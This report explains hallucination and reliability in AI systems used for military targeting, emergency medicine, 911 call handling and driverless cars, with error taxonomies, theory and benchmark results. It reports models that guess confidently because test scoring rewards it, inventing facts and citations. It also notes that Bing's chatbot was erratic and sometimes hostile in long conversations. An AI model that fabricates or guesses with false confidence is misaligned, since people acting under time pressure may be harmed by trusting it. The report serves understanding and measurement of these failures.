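# Hallucination and Reliability of AI Systems in Time-Pressured, High-Stakes Operations

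## AI systems in urgent, high-stakes work

Armies, hospitals, emergency call centres and vehicle makers use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where people have seconds, minutes or at most a few hours to act, and where a wrong answer can kill. These systems fail in several ways. A generative model, which produces text or images, can hallucinate by presenting content as fact when neither its sources nor the world support it. Other systems misclassify a real object, pass on an outdated record, or deliver a correct answer too late. Reliability, as distinct from average accuracy, is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs and how severe its failures are.

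Operational use of AI means use in live work where a system's output can lead to action before anyone has time to study it at length. Time is short, information is incomplete, and errors can be severe or irreversible. All of these conditions are present in an emergency department. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) describes patients who arrive early in an illness, intoxicated or confused, with few records or no shared language, while clinicians must quickly tell common harmless complaints from rare catastrophic ones.

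The combination is dangerous because each feature removes a usual way of coping with a wrong answer. Time pressure leaves little chance to check sources, irreversible actions can't be corrected afterwards, and when information is incomplete, a wrong answer is less likely to contradict a known fact. Whether a use counts as operational depends on the task, not the product. A sergeant who has a chatbot draft an award citation is doing office work, but asking the same chatbot which of two bridges will carry a convoy that is already moving is operational use.

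### Four kinds of system

The term "AI" covers kinds of software that have little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the military's systems type by type and concludes that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. It also calls on writers to specify whether a system advises, recommends or executes. For tracing errors, the most useful way to distinguish systems is by their inputs and outputs.

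A classifier assigns a category to an image, sound or other signal, usually with a score. In a hospital, for example, a classifier might score a head CT image for bleeding inside the skull, and if the score is above a threshold the hospital sets, the scan moves up the radiologist's queue. Because the designers fix the list of possible outputs in advance, a classifier can mislabel a truck as a tank but cannot invent details about where the truck has been.

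Fusion platforms combine many feeds, such as satellite images, radar tracks and written reports, into a single picture of the situation, often with a ranked list of options. They are the most elaborate form of decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who formally makes the decision. Such software dates from the 1970s. Wood and colleagues recount that early versions ran on decision trees that specialists built by hand, and that machine learning has since shifted the work from writing rules to training on data. A ranked list can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because of its order or what it omits.

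A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Emergency departments can use one to summarise a long patient record or draft discharge instructions. Because its output is not restricted to a predefined list, the model can summarise a new record, but it can also add a drug the patient never took.

The last kind, the agent, takes in a goal and produces actions. It is usually a language model connected to tools such as a search engine, a database or a telephone line. The model writes a command, a tool carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write the next command. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.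 Both figures come from the captain whose team built the tools, and both measure only speed. A mistake at one step becomes input to the next, and the agent may finish acting before anyone reads its output.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software first cuts the user's question into tokens, along with any instructions and documents that accompany it. The model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

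P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator or developer chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, so a 200-token answer takes 200 draws.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The bridge at the crossing is" and has only three possible next tokens, "open" with a score of 2, "closed" with 1 and "damaged" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so three users who ask the same question may get different answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "open" to about 87 percent, which makes the answer more repeatable but not more accurate. Unless the input contains a report on the bridge's condition, the 67 percent reflects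 only how well the word fits the text and what the model retains from training.

Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, producing both token by token. The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so the answer can build on the reasoning. This helps most on problems with several steps. Writing out the reasoning also takes time, and an error in it can carry through to the answer.

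Developers can also supply the model with documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program looks for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input. The model's scores then depend on those passages too. If a passage reports that engineers closed the bridge at dawn, "closed" becomes far more likely. How much this helps depends on which documents the program searches. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, offers a version of Google's Gemini that grounds its answers in stored Google search results. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members object that those results could corrupt the answers. The Army's recruiting chatbot, which MeriTalk also describes, draws instead on a curated set of approved Army procedures. This limits the questions it can answer but makes it easier to trace an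 answer to its source.

A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one because of how it is trained. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which favours correctness where someone can check. Grammar, tone and the layout of a situation report recur in millions of documents, so the model gets them right almost every time. Those documents don't record the state of a particular bridge this morning, but the model can still describe it with the same assurance and plausible detail. Hallucination has other causes, including how developers grade models, but this one is enough to mislead a reader who judges a report by how it sounds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns military commanders that language models can state false information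 confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

### Present-day uses

The largest documented example in military intelligence is the Maven Smart System, a fusion platform that the US government owns and Palantir develops. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to sort drone footage by computer vision. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws partly on Palantir's demonstrations, describes the present version. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources. Classifiers draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. A language model, Anthropic's Claude, was added in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders could then generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic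 importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. Maven therefore contains at least three of the four kinds of system, and users may have no easy way to tell which one produced a given item on the screen.

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven's user base grew from about 50,000 people in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a period that included the US air campaign against Iran, in which 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days. Officials put Maven's volume at about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*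 (2026).

One official said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and an Army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with roughly 20 people, according to figures relayed by Tom's Hardware. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This is only a rough estimate of review time at full speed, because the two figures come from different settings.

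GenAI.mil is a general-purpose portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, mainly for office tasks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that staff had built 100,000 agents with it. At the start of 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI.

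A day after one official gave the 1.7 million total, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a higher figure of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that Stanley put the figure above 2 million. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so either the officials counted different things or one of them was wrong. Most of this use is not operational, but some may become so, since the Pentagon plans to put the same models on its secret and top-secret networks.

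In emergency medicine, AI is typically used for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A model uses a patient's age, vital signs and main complaint to estimate a risk, such as that of admission to intensive care. Figures for emergency departments alone are scarce, but AI use has grown quickly across medicine. Over 80 percent of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI professionally, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and doctors often asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are less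 able to spot a wrong answer.

Emergency call centres have begun by using AI on non-emergency calls. Snohomish County, in Washington State, uses a voice assistant named Ava on its non-emergency line. Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, and the county is piloting a second tool that takes notes and brings up reference material for dispatchers during real emergencies. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes a similar assistant on a line that receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. Calls such as noise complaints are low-stakes, but some people with an emergency ring the non-emergency line by mistake, and the assistant has to recognise them and transfer the call at once. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, puts the share of American 911 centres that use, pilot or evaluate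 AI at 42 percent, based on a survey of 740 professionals; the figure combines centres that depend on the technology with those that are only looking at it.

Of these systems, driverless cars have the least time to respond. Many times a second, classifiers label what the cameras, radar and laser sensors detect, other software predicts where each pedestrian and vehicle will go, and a planner sets the steering and brakes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Nobody approves each manoeuvre beforehand, so a wrong output directly causes the car to move wrongly.

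### Where failure can arise

Failures can start in the model, its user, or the data and network around it. The model may misclassify, hallucinate or answer too slowly. These failures are most likely in settings that differ from its training data, a mismatch that CSET lists among the main hazards for military users. For example, software trained on one region's vehicles and weather may perform badly in another.

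People using an AI system may follow a wrong output, or take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well, despite evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this automation bias. Ashiq and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many false alarms stop responding to alarms, including correct ones. A patient may then be harmed even though the model's output was correct.

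The data and infrastructure that an AI system depends on can fail even when the model and its user both perform well. A system that correctly reads an outdated map will give a wrong answer, and a more capable model reading the same map will give the same one. Connections can also drop, and servers can run short of capacity. CSET groups the hazards under scope, data and human-machine interaction, which leaves little room for capacity shortages, but these shortages worry the people in charge. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley told a conference in September 2026, according to Harper, referring to computing power across the Pentagon and industry. The department is asking Congress to fund its own secure data centres, and Harper reports that the plan includes placing computing power in containers close to the troops.

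## Hallucination and the errors it is confused with

When an AI system displays a false statement, people tend to call it a hallucination, whether the error came from the model, a camera, a database or the clerk who filled in a form. The source matters because fixing one kind of error usually doesn't fix the others.

Strictly defined, a hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although it fails two tests, being supported neither by the documents the model received nor by the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, follow a common convention in calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. They also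 asked it for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

A claim can pass the test of support and fail the test of truth, or the reverse. If a report misstates the depth of a river and the model repeats the figure, the claim is supported but false. If the model adds, with no source, that the river is in flood, and it happens to be, the claim is true but unsupported. A reader can't tell this lucky guess from an invention and has just as little reason to rely on it. Support is also easier to check than truth. Anyone with the documents can compare them with the model's output. Checking truth may mean sending someone to look at the river, and under a deadline there may be time only to check support.

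### One summary, five errors

In an invented case, a logistics officer asks a language model to summarise the manifest for three trucks about to take medical supplies to a field hospital. The software also gives the model the depot's loading record, an image classifier's labels for photographs of the loading bay, and a sheet of vehicle weights and bridge limits. The summary contains five errors.

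| Error | What the summary states | What is the case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Truck 1 carries 20 doses of antivenom | No document mentions antivenom and there is none aboard | Trace each item to a line in a source and strike any item without one |
| Misclassification | Truck 2 carries propane cylinders | They are oxygen cylinders, which the classifier mislabelled | Have a person look at the photograph, then retrain the classifier on similar images |
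| Stale data | The blood is in truck 3 | It was at 06:00, but loaders moved it to truck 1 at 07:30 | Show the time of every record and refresh it before departure |
| Faithful repetition of a false input | The convoy carries 400 units of blood | A clerk typed 400 instead of 40 | Count the units and correct the manifest |
| Faulty inference from true inputs | Truck 2 can cross a bridge with a 12-tonne limit | The truck weighs 9 tonnes and its load 5, but the model compared only the load with the limit | Do the sum in ordinary software and show the working |

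Checking the summary against the documents exposes the invented antivenom immediately, and the bridge error too if the reader redoes the sum. It does not catch the errors about the propane, the location of the blood and the 400 units, because on those points the summary agrees with its inputs. A better language model helps with mostly the same errors as checking does. It is less likely to invent antivenom or get an addition wrong, but it cannot detect that a clerk added a zero unless another input contradicts the manifest or the number is obviously absurd. A more up-to-date database would correct the blood's recorded location but would not prevent the model from inventing the antivenom.

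Some errors fit more than one category. Kalai and colleagues count the miscounted Ds as a hallucination, but the model had the correct input and processed it incorrectly, which would make the error a faulty inference in the table. The label also depends on which component an investigator examines. In the propane case, the image software made a misclassification, and the language model accurately repeated the word "propane" that it received. To find the fault, an investigator needs a record of each component's inputs and outputs.

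Outdated data can cause deaths without any hallucination. After an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, former military officials blamed outdated records that people had compiled, according to Military Times.

### Misclassification in military imagery

The best-known misclassification figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's fusion platform. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

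Military Times repeated these numbers in the present tense in 2026, but they describe Maven before its rapid growth, and quoting them as its current accuracy would be a stale-data error. They are also a poor guide to consequences, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between a tank the software missed and a tractor it labelled a tank. They do show that accuracy differed at least as much between good and bad conditions as between the software and human analysts, so an average taken over mostly clear days would have misled a commander on a foggy day.

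More recent testimony is consistent with this, though it comes from one manufacturer and a different war. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front, because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it better suited to large offensives against targets in the open.

A classifier can also report much more confidence than its accuracy justifies. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for Air Force intelligence, said it was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, implying that the remedy was better images. Checking the output against documents, the standard remedy for hallucination,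 would not have helped.

### Why language models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination by comparing writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model that would be bad at judging validity must also be bad at writing valid statements.

The argument starts with an imaginary test. Half of its statements are valid ones, drawn from the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and to reject it otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

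err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that the model misjudges. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text.

To prove the bound, we consider the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a tenth of all errors, each of those errors has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's output, so together they make up more than a tenth of it. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and δ is near zero, then rejected statements must also make up about a tenth of the model's output. Nearly all of that tenth consists of errors, because there are at most |V| valid statements, each with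 a probability of 1/|E| or less, and they can account for very little of it. Adding the two parts gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up half the test.

With birthdays, for example, every question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The correction |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percent. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10 percent of statements about birthdays must therefore give a wrong date in at least 19.5 percent of its own answers. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, which are expected to raise the error rate further.

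Models make fewer errors on facts that follow a pattern. They rarely misspell words, for example, because spelling is largely regular. A person's birthday is an arbitrary fact that can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. For such facts, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower limit on the error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in training. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the fraction of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If many facts appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all.

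The 2025 version of the theorem also covers prompts and the reply "I don't know". With N training examples, of which a share sr answer a question that occurs nowhere else in the data, it holds with at least 99 percent probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and let 20 million of them be the only mention of that person's birthday. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146. A model with δ at zero must err on at least about 18 percent of such questions. As N grows, only the third term shrinks, so the limit approaches about 19.5 percent.

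The bound is an average over questions, weighted by how often they appear in the training text, so a model can still answer almost perfectly when asked for Einstein's birthday, which appears there many times. The training text can't contain the answer to an operational question such as the state of a bridge this morning, so a model without a current report can only guess or decline to answer.

Rare facts are one of several causes. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted Ds to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 works on tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also repeat errors from their training text and make mistakes on questions unlike any in it.

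The argument so far concerns base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues argue that so much hallucination remains because of how the field grades its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. It would on average score 10 points and give 90 false answers if it guessed every time, and it would score nothing if it declined to answer. A developer who tunes models to rank higher on these tests will therefore end up with one that guesses. The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

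They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right, and the 100 guesses would lose 800 points. Under the usual scoring, guessing is mathematically the best strategy. It is plausible, but harder to prove, that finished products still hallucinate mainly because developers pursue high scores.

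### How often current models hallucinate

One widely followed test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise guessing. It measures factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable texts and people review them. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero.

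The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easily misread as the share of the model's answers that are false. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported a rate of 72.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly, a record at the time, so the rate applies only to the remaining third. For every 1,000 questions, it got 672 right and about 238 wrong, so roughly one in four of the answers it gave was false. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a lower hallucination rate, 63.6 percent, but also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, and the two models tied on the net score.

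Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Carbon also has the highest net score, 54, against 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, which still leads on accuracy with 68 percent. By these figures, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong and mostly declines the rest. Carbon would usually be the better choice for someone who must act on an answer without checking it, though someone who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1.

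A year earlier no model offered that choice. When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports the company's lowest fabrication rate yet in internal testing but gives no figure for comparison.

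Recall is only part of the problem, since operational systems usually work from documents. HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, tests models with and without pages retrieved by web search. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best system in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent without search. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking with search reached 38.2 percent. The study dates from February 2026 and newer models have replaced both, so these rates are probably out of date.

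The pattern of errors is likely to last longer. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude's citations with a nonexistent or wrong source from 38.6 to 7 percent. The share in which the source did not support the claim was still 29.5 percent, down from 83.9 percent. A real reference attached to an invented detail is harder to catch than a made-up reference, because a hurried reader may stop after confirming that the document exists.

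A rate of 4 percent on one test and 30 percent on another thus reflects differences in measurement more than differences in honesty. Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions a model failed to answer correctly, while HalluHard divides by the number of cases. Both use deliberately hard questions. Answer length also matters, because a short factual answer contains one claim that can be false and a page of medical guidance contains dozens. HalluHard found that models that reasoned at greater length wrote more detailed answers, with more room for error. Model size matters too. Without search, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano hallucinated in 85.1 percent of cases and the full GPT-5 in 71.8 percent. None of these rates predicts how often a model will invent an item when it summarises a manifest, so somebody has to test it on manifests to find out.

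### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, although several theorists have concluded that hallucination can never be eliminated. Some of their proofs build on the halting problem, a classic result about what no computer program can decide, to show that no computable model can verify every truth. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the theorists' conclusion, a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it reproduces the training text very badly, so δ is large and their lower limit on errors no longer rules out zero errors. They therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

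The reply is logically decisive but hard to put into practice. A system that declines too often is useless, and models are only partly able to decline just when their answer would have been wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, trace the difficulty to the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and attaches "60 percent confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to withhold.

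Researchers measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Yona and colleagues report that scores on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies they review. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25 percent of questions and discriminates at 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At 0.85 it still lost about 28 percent of them, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

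These losses are simulated, and the discrimination scores come partly from old models such as GPT-4. The October 2026 results for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that a model can now keep its errors near 5 percent and still answer well over half of a hard test correctly. The number of correct answers it withheld to keep its errors that low is unknown.

Yona and colleagues define hallucination as confident error, which fits the words "presents as fact" in the definition above. Instead of having a model either answer or decline, they propose that it answer and express uncertainty when it is uncertain, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They call the underlying ability metacognition, which means being aware of one's own uncertainty and able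 to act on it. They argue that this is feasible because the wording has to match only the model's internal state, not the outside world, and developers can in principle measure that state. An agent would also use this awareness of uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust the results.

Current models express uncertainty poorly and tend to sound sure when they are not. Training them to hedge is also risky. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to express doubt about rare names without drawing on its internal state. Others object that users prefer decisive answers, but Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the whole text. A harder problem in urgent work is that doubt helps only someone who can act on it. "The bridge is probably open, but I am unsure" is useful to a convoy commander with time to send a scout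 ahead. It is much less useful to a driver already on the approach, and the hedge may be lost by the time a third person relays the message by radio.

Some errors would remain even if models expressed their uncertainty perfectly. A model that has learned the same falsehood from many documents will give the same wrong answer every time and accurately report that it is confident. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes, and the only remedy they offer is to improve the model's knowledge.

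## Reliability as distinct from average accuracy

A system that makes the same mistakes every time can be easier to work with than one that errs unpredictably. Suppose a hospital tests two programs that read drug charts, and each reads 90 percent of them correctly. The steady program misreads every chart from one clinic, which uses an old form and supplies 100 of every 1,000 charts, and reads all the others correctly. The erratic program has a one-in-ten chance of misreading any chart. Staff can give the clinic's 100 charts to a pharmacist and let the steady program read the other 900 without error. With the erratic program, nobody knows which charts to pull out. A pharmacist with time to check 100 charts will find about 10 of the roughly 100 errors and miss the rest. To catch them all, the pharmacist would have to read every chart, so the program would save no work.

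This division of work depends on staff knowing about the clinic. Until someone notices the pattern, the steady program is just as dangerous, and its errors all fall on the same patients. But testing can reveal a stable pattern, whereas random errors have no pattern to find. Staff can reduce random errors by running the program several times and taking the majority reading. If errors are independent from one run to the next, a majority of five readings is right 99.1 percent of the time. The extra runs take time or computing power, and they help little if the program tends to repeat its errors.

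### Four dimensions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure such differences. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries judge dangerous machinery, and found the same four concerns in each. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can detect when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how much harm its failures do.

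Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for AI agents, because an agent may meet tasks, tools and web pages that its designers never listed, and because people disagree about what counts as a failure, such as when an agent reaches the right result by a forbidden step. Their measures are a substitute until the field settles these questions. The measures exclude deliberate attacks and availability, which they regard as a property of the servers rather than the agent.

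### Consistency over repeated attempts

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs the same task several times and records p, the share of attempts that succeed. The score for the task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

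At p = 0.8 the score is only 0.36. Two other measures show what that means in practice. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.8, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 99.97 percent, and its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 33 percent. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can try five versions of some code and keep the one that runs, while pass^5 matters to a call centre that needs five similar calls handled correctly in a row. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth also has an average accuracy of 80 percent, but its consistency is 1, and its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80 percent.

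Real attempts may not be independent. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study of routine office work by the data vendor Toloka, describes failures as stable, meaning that a retry gives the same wrong answer. To the extent that this happens, pass@5 is lower and pass^5 is higher than the formula predicts.

Consistency scores from the paper's preprint need care because its formula was faulty. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula divided the sample variance, which has K − 1 in its denominator where K is the number of runs, by p(1 − p). For any task with mixed results, that ratio is K/(K − 1), or 1.25 with five runs. Subtracting it from 1 gives a negative number, which the software raised to zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three, and the metric measured only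 the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used this formula for the outcome consistency range of 30 to 75 percent they gave in *New Paper*, and Princeton University's *Methodology* still prints the formula.

Even the corrected score does not measure how well an agent performs. Princeton University's *Benchmark* includes results for GAIA, a test of general research tasks. The least accurate model on GAIA fails consistently, answering 12.9 percent of the questions correctly and tying for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84.

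The full consistency score also covers the actions an agent takes, their order, and its use of time and computing resources. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on another run of the same request. Both answers may be right, but under a deadline the longer run may finish too late.

Consistency within a single run also matters, because an agent's work has many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability q and any error ruins the task, an n-step task succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. Raising each step to 99.9 percent brings the total to about 90 percent. An agent that corrects its mistakes will do better than this estimate, while one that treats an early mistake as fact may do worse at every later step. Microsoft faced a version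 of this problem in 2023, when its Bing chatbot became erratic and sometimes hostile in long conversations, and the company responded by limiting their length.

### Confidence as a warning

If an agent can't be right every time, it can still be useful if it warns people when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent, after each task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and then compare the ratings with the results. To measure calibration, they sort the tasks into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each:

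Calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total. Discrimination, the chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure, is known formally as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

The Brier score combines both properties. With cᵢ for the confidence on task i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

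Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that review computer code. One reports 70 percent confidence in every review, and the other reports 95 percent when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. If each is right on 70 of 100 reviews, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Always 70% confident | 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.125 |
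| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.029 |

The agent that varies its confidence is less well calibrated, but a person who checks every review with a rating below 50 will catch all its errors. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.

### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, supplied 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. People typically get over 90 percent of them right. In the second, τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent acts as an airline customer-service clerk, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline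 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Each model attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so that the remaining variation came mostly from sources such as rounding in the hardware and changing loads on the servers. They then changed the conditions in several ways. They had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times in the way people really type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They changed the format of dates and data fields, and they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors. The robustness score for each kind of change is

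R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

so a model that falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9.

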